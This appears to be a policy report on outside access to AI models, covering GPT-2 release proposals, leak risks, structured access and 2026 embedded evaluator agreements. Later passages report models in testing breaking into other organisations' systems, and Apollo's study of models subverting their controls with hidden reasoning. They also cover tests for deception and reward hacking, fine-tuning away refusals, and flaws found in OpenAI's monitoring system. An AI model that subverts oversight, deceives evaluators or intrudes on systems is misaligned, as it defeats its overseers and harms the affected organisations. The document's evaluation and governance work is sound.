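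Under this plan, OpenAI would still have decided when to release the full GPT-2, but it would not have picked the partners. The Washington team and the two Brown students would have been strong candidates, since they wanted to study the model and were able to build their own. Partners could also have criticised GPT-2 without risking their access to its successor.

The Stanford researchers leaned towards release. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, they focused on people who could use a published model but could not build one. They concluded, less cautiously, that the benefits of release outweighed the harm such people would do, and they also offered no measurements.

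In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford put forward a more detailed plan in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. They observed that developers' policies had come to differ widely. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public an interface, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. Liang and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree on a policy, and instead proposed a review board that would consider one request at a time and let norms develop from its decisions, much as judges build up case law.

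For the full GPT-2 in May 2019, the procedure would have gone like this:

1. OpenAI publishes a call for proposals, naming the model and the research it most wants, such as work on bias and detection.
2. CTEC, the centre that studied extremist uses, sends in two or three pages. It explains that it needs the weights for fine-tuning, how much computing power it needs, and how it will keep its extremist models from spreading.
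3. At least three reviewers, one of them from OpenAI, assess the scientific merit, the importance and the plan for managing risks. They can question CTEC and negotiate over the type of access.
4. The board's chairs recommend approval, rejection or deferral, and OpenAI makes the final decision.
5. If OpenAI approves, it gives CTEC what they agreed on.

This board would have been weaker than the one proposed in 2021, because the developer could overrule it. Liang and colleagues were trying to design something that developers would join. The board's power would have come from publicity, since the community would see when a developer went against a recommendation. When OpenAI offered the Washington team only a limited demo, nobody outside the two groups had to hear about it at the time. With a board, OpenAI would have had to refuse openly, and a reviewer might have pointed out that the team could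 build a substitute.

Liang and colleagues also thought that access should match the project. For a study like Cornell's, the developer can run the model itself and give the researchers the output. This keeps the developer in close control, but its staff have to do the work. It also does not suit researchers who need to try one thing after another.

### Guidance for companies

Sixteen days after the Stanford post, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21, which all sold access to language models, issued the *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*. It recommends that providers publish rules against harmful uses and enforce them, for instance by filtering content and approving customers' applications before launch. It also recommends that providers test their models, document the weaknesses, seek a wide range of opinions and publish what they learn about safety. According to VentureBeat's *What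 development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs really means*, Anthropic, Google's cloud business, CSET and the Stanford center supported it.

Had these principles applied in May 2019, OpenAI would have had to write rules of use and document GPT-2's known faults. It would not have had to show the full model to anyone before release, because the principles have no clause on early access. The companies hoped the principles would also be useful to developers who publish weights, but a developer cannot filter the use of a downloaded copy or cut off access to it. Of all the proposals, this one had the clearest backing from companies and would have changed the least about how OpenAI shared GPT-2.

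The Partnership returned to the subject in October 2023, when it opened its *Model Deployment Guidance* for public comment shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain (Partnership on AI, 2023). People from Meta and Microsoft had helped develop the 22 guidelines. A developer enters the type of model and the planned type of release on a website and receives a selection of them.

Partnership on AI's expanded *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) recommends that developers who keep the most advanced models behind an interface give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to test them properly before deployment. It also recommends that developers choose independent testers who have a reason to look for faults, and publish the methods and results unless doing so would be dangerous.

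GPT-2 would probably have counted as one of these models in 2019 because it wrote so much better than earlier ones. If so, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend the demo it offered the Washington team. But the guidance does not define "enough", and OpenAI could have argued that four partners were enough. The Partnership on AI notes that making outside audits work well is still an open challenge.

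OpenAI meant to publish GPT-2's weights eventually, so the website's advice on open release is also relevant. When the blogger Boucher tried the website in 2023 with the settings for an advanced model and open access, it recommended beginning with restricted access and a staged rollout. Boucher took this as a polite way of saying "don't do that". The recommendation is close to what OpenAI was already doing in May 2019.

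The proposals compare as follows on the practical questions. "None known" means there is no sign that anyone has put the proposal into practice as designed.

| Proposal | Who decides | The model in the meantime | Who pays | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recommendations, 2019 | The developer | Lent to vetted partners | Not stated | Partial trials through the Partnership |
| Reviewers' vote, 2019 | Reviewers | Smaller version open to study | Not stated | None known |
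| Menu of release practices, 2019 | The developer, with expert advice | Depends on the option chosen | Funders, not named | Some measures, by single companies |
| Ten factors, 2019 | Left open | Left open | Not stated | None known |
| Six recommendations, 2021 | A separate panel, for papers | Staged or restricted if risky | Mostly authors and reviewers, with their time | Similar rules on papers already existed |
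| Staged-release board, 2021 | The board chooses recipients, the developer the date | Open to the board's choices | Not stated | None known |
| Review board, 2022 | The developer, after the board's advice | Open to approved projects | Not stated | None known |
| Joint statement, 2022 | The developer | Not covered | The developer | Three signatories and four supporters |
| Deployment guidance, 2023 | The developer | Restricted, with outside testing | The developer supplies computing power | Voluntary |

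### Delay, capture and enforcement

Vetting researchers in advance would give them more time to review a model before others replicate it. Suppose a new board had started work on 15 May 2019, taken six weeks to choose researchers and four more to settle their contracts. The researchers would have received the full GPT-2 on 24 July, about four weeks before Brown students released a near equivalent for anyone to download on 22 August. Researchers from an already vetted pool could have had fourteen weeks.

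The Partnership acknowledged that reviews might be too slow for the field and that slow reviews would make researchers resent the process. Its main solution was to start reviews before the work is finished. Liang and colleagues wanted to keep applications short and let reviewers and applicants talk directly. These measures would shorten a review, but only a standing arrangement set up in advance would have saved most of the ten weeks in this example.

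A release could also be delayed indefinitely. Because nobody can undo a release, an extremely cautious developer would publish nothing. Crootof warns that this reasoning could stop useful technology from spreading, so she includes the harm done by withholding among her ten factors. A fixed date for reconsidering the decision would be a stronger safeguard. Review panels are also poorly placed to correct a hasty approval, because they cannot recall published weights the way a university's ethics board can halt a medical study halfway through.

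Capture is a more serious problem for the boards. Large companies know the most about such models and have the most to gain from rules that suit them. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that outside bodies could manage standard procedures, to keep power from concentrating in a few research groups. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with the technology. They wanted a balanced board that included universities and civil society.

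Such a balance would have been hard to find in 2019. Google, an obvious candidate for a seat, was helping several groups to copy GPT-2 and had a related design of its own. Independent institutions also have ties to companies. The Stanford center received money from Google and Microsoft, though it states that this funding was not directly related to its 2021 report. Liang and colleagues recommended publishing the reasons for each decision by default, which would at least have let outsiders look for favouritism.

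None of the proposals could have forced anyone to comply. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe the "defector problem", in which a group ignores an agreement and gains an advantage over those who keep it. They argue that a practice can still do some good even if it only slows the spread of a dangerous tool. Crootof suggests making risk assessments a condition of research grants and government contracts, and using liability for harm to encourage care. The Partnership looked to conferences to encourage compliance, because researchers need publications for their careers.

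Each of these measures would have reached some people in 2019 but missed the ones who mattered most. Leahy had no grant or academic career to protect, and the Brown students announced their model in a blog post. But both depended on free computing time from Google. A supplier could have asked anyone requesting a large cluster to consult the original developer before publishing a copy. The proposals concentrated on developers, researchers and conferences. They gave computing suppliers no such role, and Google had a commercial reason not to volunteer for it.

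### Outside access since 2024

The later documents are more specific about testing than about who is entitled to do it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) makes eight recommendations, the last of which is an independently mediated programme for giving researchers access. Stanford's researchers had proposed something similar in 2021, but evidently nobody had yet set it up. At a Stanford workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Partnership's list of posts on its deployment guidance, under *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, ends in November 2024.

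The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, describes how its members use outside assessments to confirm their safety claims or add expertise they lack. The firms do this "where appropriate", which leaves much to their judgement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

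Funding for outside evaluators is no more settled than it was in 2019. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that charities have filled part of the funding gap but cannot support a large and reliable group of evaluators. Under its plan, the leading companies would pay into a common fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring them together and provide the first instalment. Evaluators paid from the fund would depend less on any one company than if that company hired them directly. But the companies would still be paying for their own inspection, so the fund would need managers whom they could not replace after a bad report.

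The most recent common guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It is meant for outside evaluators and covers choosing a test, designing the procedure, running it and finding the errors. It would have been useful to OpenAI's partners, who had to invent most of their methods. It has no section on how evaluators get access to an unreleased model.

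## Leaks, and access without handing over the weights

A developer that wants outsiders to study an unreleased model can give them a copy of the weights, or it can keep the weights and run the model for them. Weights are stored as ordinary computer files, so a recipient can duplicate them, and the developer can't erase the duplicates. A contract can require the recipient to delete its copy when the project ends, but the developer can't check whether another copy exists, and a stranger who downloads a leaked copy won't have signed the contract.

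### The chance of a leak

Each further recipient is another place from which the file can escape. Suppose each of n recipients leaks the model with probability p, independently of the others. Each then keeps it safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients, the number of OpenAI's partners, and about 26% with thirty, roughly the number of Grover's. If each has a 5% chance, the figures are 19% and 79%. For thirty recipients to be as safe as four at 1%, each would have to be about seven times less likely to leak. These figures are only illustrative, because there is no good estimate of how often vetted research groups leak models.

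In practice, leaks by different recipients are not independent. If thirty universities keep their copies with the same storage company, one break-in could expose all of them. For a given p, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one leak. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance stays at 1% however many recipients there are. But p may rise with n, because a leaker is harder to identify among thirty recipients than among four, so people may take less care. A recipient is also usually a team. If each of ten members has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the team's chance is about 1%.

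### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In 2022 Stability AI planned a staged release of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. People would first use it on the company's servers and get the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI already planned to publish them, so the leak only shortened the time it had set aside for study.

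Meta lost more control over LLaMA, a language model it announced in February 2023. It had released the weights to approved researchers and government organisations, as Fortune (2023) describes, and other researchers could apply for them. On 3 March, a week after the first applications, somebody posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file on to one another, so there was no single server that Meta could get shut down.

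Two American senators wrote to Meta that June, complaining that its vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office. Stricter vetting would probably have helped, but Meta was inviting applications from a whole research community, and a single careless or defiant recipient could publish the file. Meta said it would continue its open research.

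Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, thinks restrictions on a downloadable model are unreliable. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer can't tell whether someone has passed on the weights, lent a password or let a colleague watch the screen. She still thinks restrictions help somewhat, because they make sharing harder.

### How an interface keeps the model at a distance

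The service through which OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 worked roughly like this:

1. A person applies to OpenAI, which decides whether to grant access.
2. The user types a prompt into a web page, or writes a program that sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands by which one program can use another.
3. OpenAI's computers run the model on the prompt and send back the text. The weights stay where they are.
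4. OpenAI can record the prompt and the reply, check them against its rules and block the user.

OpenAI had let some GPT-2 partners use a sampling interface, but with GPT-3 this became the normal way to access a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the controls that such an interface allowed. OpenAI treated some uses, such as picking out keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A developer can also cap the number of requests, give some users more privileges than others, and withdraw a feature that turns out to be harmful.

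Companies that built products on GPT-3 had to keep them narrow. For example, a company could build a mathematics chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges above each user's question. One sample would show the chatbot declining a question about politics, in the hope that GPT-3 would follow the pattern. The samples passed through OpenAI's computers with every question, so OpenAI could in theory notice if the company changed them.

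Shevlane calls this approach structured access. A developer lets people use a model through a controlled interaction that prevents harmful uses and stops users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the limits. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argues that weights are both information and a tool. A developer that shares information about a useful but risky model can't pick an amount that allows only the good uses. Microsoft tried to do this by leaving out its chatbot's reply code, but people got either no use of the model or full use of it. An interface lets people use the tool without receiving the information.

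Developers can also build limits into a model file that people run themselves. Researchers have encrypted weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. They have also built models whose performance is ruined if the weights are changed, which discourages fine-tuning. Shevlane thinks it will be hard to make such methods work, because the user controls the computer.

Researchers can do much less when the developer keeps the weights. Someone with the weights can examine any part of the model, change it, and repeat the experiment years later. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-3 service in 2020 could do little more than send prompts and read replies. The researcher also depended on OpenAI to keep the same version running, and every test could leave a record on OpenAI's computers.

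### Interfaces can leak too

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about forty companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from details that hackers had earlier taken from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's system.

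David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, was not surprised. He pointed out that thousands of people at the forty companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the formula above would give an 86% chance that at least one did. When outsiders use a model through an interface, the number of people with passwords can matter more than the number of organisations.

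The headline called this a leak, but there is no report that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the intruders out, which Meta could not do after somebody posted LLaMA. But Anthropic had to notice them first, and Bloomberg reported that the group still had access about two weeks after the announcement.

An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many of its replies and training another model on them, a method called distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Caps on requests slow distillation, but they also limit honest researchers who need many replies.

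### What each depth of access permits

How much a researcher can learn through an interface depends on what the developer connects to it. Many writers speak of black-box access when a researcher sees only what goes in and comes out, white-box access when the researcher can examine and change everything inside, and grey-box access for the range in between. The kinds of access differ in what they permit and in what they put at risk:

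| What the researcher gets | What it permits | What a leak or misuse could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Tests for dangerous abilities, bias and ways round the safeguards | Material for training an imitation |
| Probabilities of possible next words | Measurement of rare answers and small differences | The dimensions of the network |
| Fine-tuning | A search for abilities that safety training hides | A version without safeguards |
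| Internal activations | Study of how the model arrives at an answer | Clues for rebuilding parts of the model |
| Weights | All of the above, without the developer's help | The whole model |
| Training records | A check on whether a behaviour comes from the data | Methods that competitors could copy |

Testers need far fewer samples if they can see the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who collects 100 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If the tester can read the probability of each word, they can multiply these probabilities, as in the rule for GPT-2, and get the probability of that exact answer in one step. The model could word the same answer in many other ways, so some sampling is still necessary.

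When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to answer or has only been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning it on suitable examples can remove the refusal. A developer can also lend testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes the model refuse. Testers can use this version with ordinary prompting alone.

Activations are the values a network's units take while it processes an input. Researchers study them to try to explain why a model gave an answer, for instance by setting part of the network to zero and seeing what changes. They often want gradients too, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model without knowing the values it held,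 and can train a second program on activations without seeing them. A developer can therefore allow some of this work through an interface that never displays the model's internals.

Training records matter because the same behaviour can have several causes. Bucknall and Trager describe a writer who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the writer that the model had not been trained this way, so the explanation failed. A developer could prevent such mistakes without handing over the whole dataset by saying how it trained the model, or by letting researchers ask a limited number of times whether a given passage was in the data.

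### From black-box tests to three levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that seeing only a model's outputs is not enough for a serious audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, their habits influence which ones they try, and they can misjudge why the model gave a reply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a necessary minimum because such tests give direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a necessary minimum may still be too little for some purposes, but it is difficult to decide which purposes need more.

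Bucknall and Trager studied what researchers did in practice by examining 66 papers on AI safety and interviewing 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 papers on models' internal workings did. Almost three quarters of the papers on making models behave as users want involved fine-tuning.

These counts depend on what access researchers had as well as on what was useful, because nobody could study activations through an API that didn't offer them. The search also started from publications by five AI organisations, some of which had large models of their own, so the sample probably overstates how much access a typical researcher had. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used the company's own models. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a model that its authors or their organisation had built, while ten used downloadable models.

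In the interviews, seven researchers, all at universities, said that lack of access often decided whether they took on a project. One wanted to study how models change under fine-tuning and could not do so without fine-tuning access. Downloadable models were a poor substitute for some projects because in 2023 they often lacked the abilities that made the largest models interesting. Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" for trusted people, with fine-tuning, output probabilities, more information about training, groups of related models for comparison, and continued access to old versions.

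By 2026 the discussion had moved on to what developers should offer for a particular test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access with minimal information, for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2:** grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. It includes probabilities, fine-tuning and some view of the activations.
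- **AL3:** white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large advance or when the decision to release depends on the results.

On this scale, CTEC's work on GPT-2 would have needed AL2, and Cornell's less than AL1. The scheme gives developers and testers a common vocabulary, and Hurel and colleagues adopted it. But it is partly circular, because a developer has to judge how capable or risky a model is before choosing how thoroughly outsiders may test it. If it underestimates the model, it would give outsiders the access least likely to reveal the mistake.

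Any level of access is less useful when testers have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests but have no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A tester who receives fine-tuning access on Monday and must report on Friday may hardly use it. But a developer may change the model during a long test, and the results may then not describe the version it releases.

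### Secure rooms and remote systems

An evaluator can get deep access without receiving the weights by visiting the developer and working on its machines. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including background checks, escorts, rooms for reading documents, and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network.

A remote system can achieve much the same. The developer creates an account that closes automatically on a set date and shows the evaluator only what the project requires. The evaluator can run calculations on the model's internals but can't download them, and the system records each session. Hurel and colleagues also recommend secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer that protect data while a program uses it. Shevlane suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the researcher sends an analysis program to the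 developer, who runs it and returns the results. This reveals little about the model, but the researcher has to trust the developer to run the program properly and on the right version of the model.

Even limited access to a model can reveal more than its owner intends. Solaiman notes that outsiders used a testing tool from the volunteer group EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model's output probabilities can reveal the dimensions of its network, and that someone with access to its activations and gradients might recover some of its weights.

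In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues used workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault. In testing, much of this danger depends on which copy the evaluator changes, since a planted fault will not reach the public if the developer provides a separate copy and deletes it afterwards. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft whichever copy is used, and ordinary prompting still carries some risk. Hurel and colleagues also warn about accounts that stay open after a project ends, which a developer can easily prevent with automatic expiry.

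Charnock and colleagues expect the safeguards to take up the time of developers' staff, who may be scarce or inexperienced in such work. Secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once, and some other privacy tools are still too inefficient for large computations. When Hurel and colleagues published their report in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access.

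### Who can afford access, and who grants it

An interface spares researchers the expense of running a large model, but they may have to pay for every reply. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that this gets expensive for anyone who wants statistically significant results. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of N replies, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N)

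In the worst case, when q is one half, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 9,600 replies. Comparing three models on ten kinds of prompt would take about 288,000, and halving the margin would quadruple that number. OpenAI had a programme of subsidised access, but Bucknall and Trager doubted that it lowered the cost enough.

Even when the weights are free, researchers still have to pay for computing. Solaiman points out that ordinary computers are unlikely to run the largest models, and Bucknall and Trager heard that fine-tuning the largest downloadable ones was too costly and complicated for some academics. For a poor laboratory, a subsidised interface with fine-tuning may be more useful than weights it can't run. Security rules can add to the burden. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they receive access, and a company can prepare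 for that more easily than two students can.

Small developers may be unable to afford the servers and staff to run an interface. Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities. This would save each developer the cost of its own system, but it would also put many unreleased models in one place, where a thief could find them.

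Critics object that structured access leaves too much power with developers. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. He also doubts that open access makes power more equal, since an employee can't use a workplace surveillance program to monitor the boss. These are reasonable answers to someone who wants every model published, but they are less helpful to a researcher whose access depends on the company under study. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have, and letting a neutral third party decide which uses of a model to allow.

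*Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have the same access as a developer's own employees. Researchers increasingly want to use the strongest models in their work as well as test them, and outsiders limited to weaker models would get less done. Research work would require far more use of the models than a short series of tests, and each extra account would give an intruder another way in.

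## What outside evaluators and defenders may see and publish

In 2019, OpenAI's research partners ran GPT-2 on their own machines or prompted it through an interface. By late 2026, some private evaluators were examining unreleased models in the offices of the companies that made them. These evaluators can see much more than the GPT-2 partners could, including training records and internal test results, so their agreements have to specify what they may look at and how much of it they may publish.

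### From first contact to published report

OpenAI traces its support for outside tests of unfinished models to GPT-4, released in 2023. Before the release, it gave outside teams a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, to test with their own methods. In answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model had also received early checkpoints, as well as the final candidates for release.

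METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, was one of those testers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR was worried about how little time it had to test o3, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Rushing such a test biases it toward underestimating the model, because a tester who stops early can easily miss an ability the model has but will seldom credit it with one it lacks.

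METR also thought that testing abilities before release was not enough to manage the risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models still in testing had broken into other organisations' systems, which supported this view. In the *Science* piece *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting these incidents but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified them. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Six companies also signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

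The developer still chooses who comes in. What happens next is easiest to follow in the case of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, which set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* in November 2026:

1. Transluce and OpenAI agree on a subject. Transluce will examine the internal tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend).
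2. OpenAI vets each member of the team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
3. For six weeks from early December, the team works at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. It can also read selected tests, transcripts and safety documents.
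4. If the team wants to see more, it asks, and OpenAI decides.
5. Transluce sends its report to OpenAI, which can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
6. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
7. Transluce publishes the redacted report, and the committee receives the full one.

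Six weeks contain 30 weekdays. Even after subtracting the winter holidays, that is more than the 20 business days that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Transluce is more limited in what it may publish, because it can't report results on internal-only models. If it found that a released model was honest with its testers and an unreleased one was not, the board's committee would learn about both models, but the public would learn only about the released one.

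Transluce will say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has some reason to soften criticism in its first report. Researchers who test a company's public service without an agreement are even more vulnerable to pressure because, as Stanford HAI points out, the company can restrict their accounts.

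Evaluators also have information to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of test questions. If a developer learns the questions, it may train on them, perhaps by accident, and the next model's score will be less informative. The questions are harder to hide when evaluators run their tests on the developer's machines.

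### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced the most generous terms so far. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

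Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share design details where they really matter. METR doesn't let its other researchers see the team's work, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

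Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The two sides negotiated these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets.

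METR is in the highest of three tiers and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the second tier can too, but they get less access. Those in the first, the lowest, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review, so SecureBio has more to gain from pleasing the company than evaluators in the higher tiers do.

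Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

METR is more financially independent of AI companies than some other evaluators. It takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture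 and has admitted that pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The questions are whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model can subvert controls without leaving visible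 reasoning, finding no subversion in the records of internal use is not very reassuring.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can interview only staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. An assessor approached by anyone else at OpenAI must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

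A further rule covers what employees say, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that managers ignored a warning, for example, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from written records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it is also likely to hold back remarks that would help an investigator decide where to look.

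METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

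| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 partners, 2019 | The weights, an interface, or both | OpenAI had to approve each paper and could refuse only on safety grounds |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and staff, but no customer data, legal advice or model designs | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence and must confirm employees' statements that Apollo can't establish independently |
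| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Independent, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Independent, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, through Goodfire's own software | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

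In 2019 OpenAI could block a partner's paper, but partners could normally include their data in papers it approved. The new assessors are freer to publish their conclusions, but OpenAI can remove the supporting evidence. Because readers then have to trust the assessor, it is important that Apollo and Transluce may say when redactions have weakened their case. Outside reviewers at OpenAI have not always had this right. For a pilot review in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. They had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

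Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What METR saw at Anthropic and what the public saw

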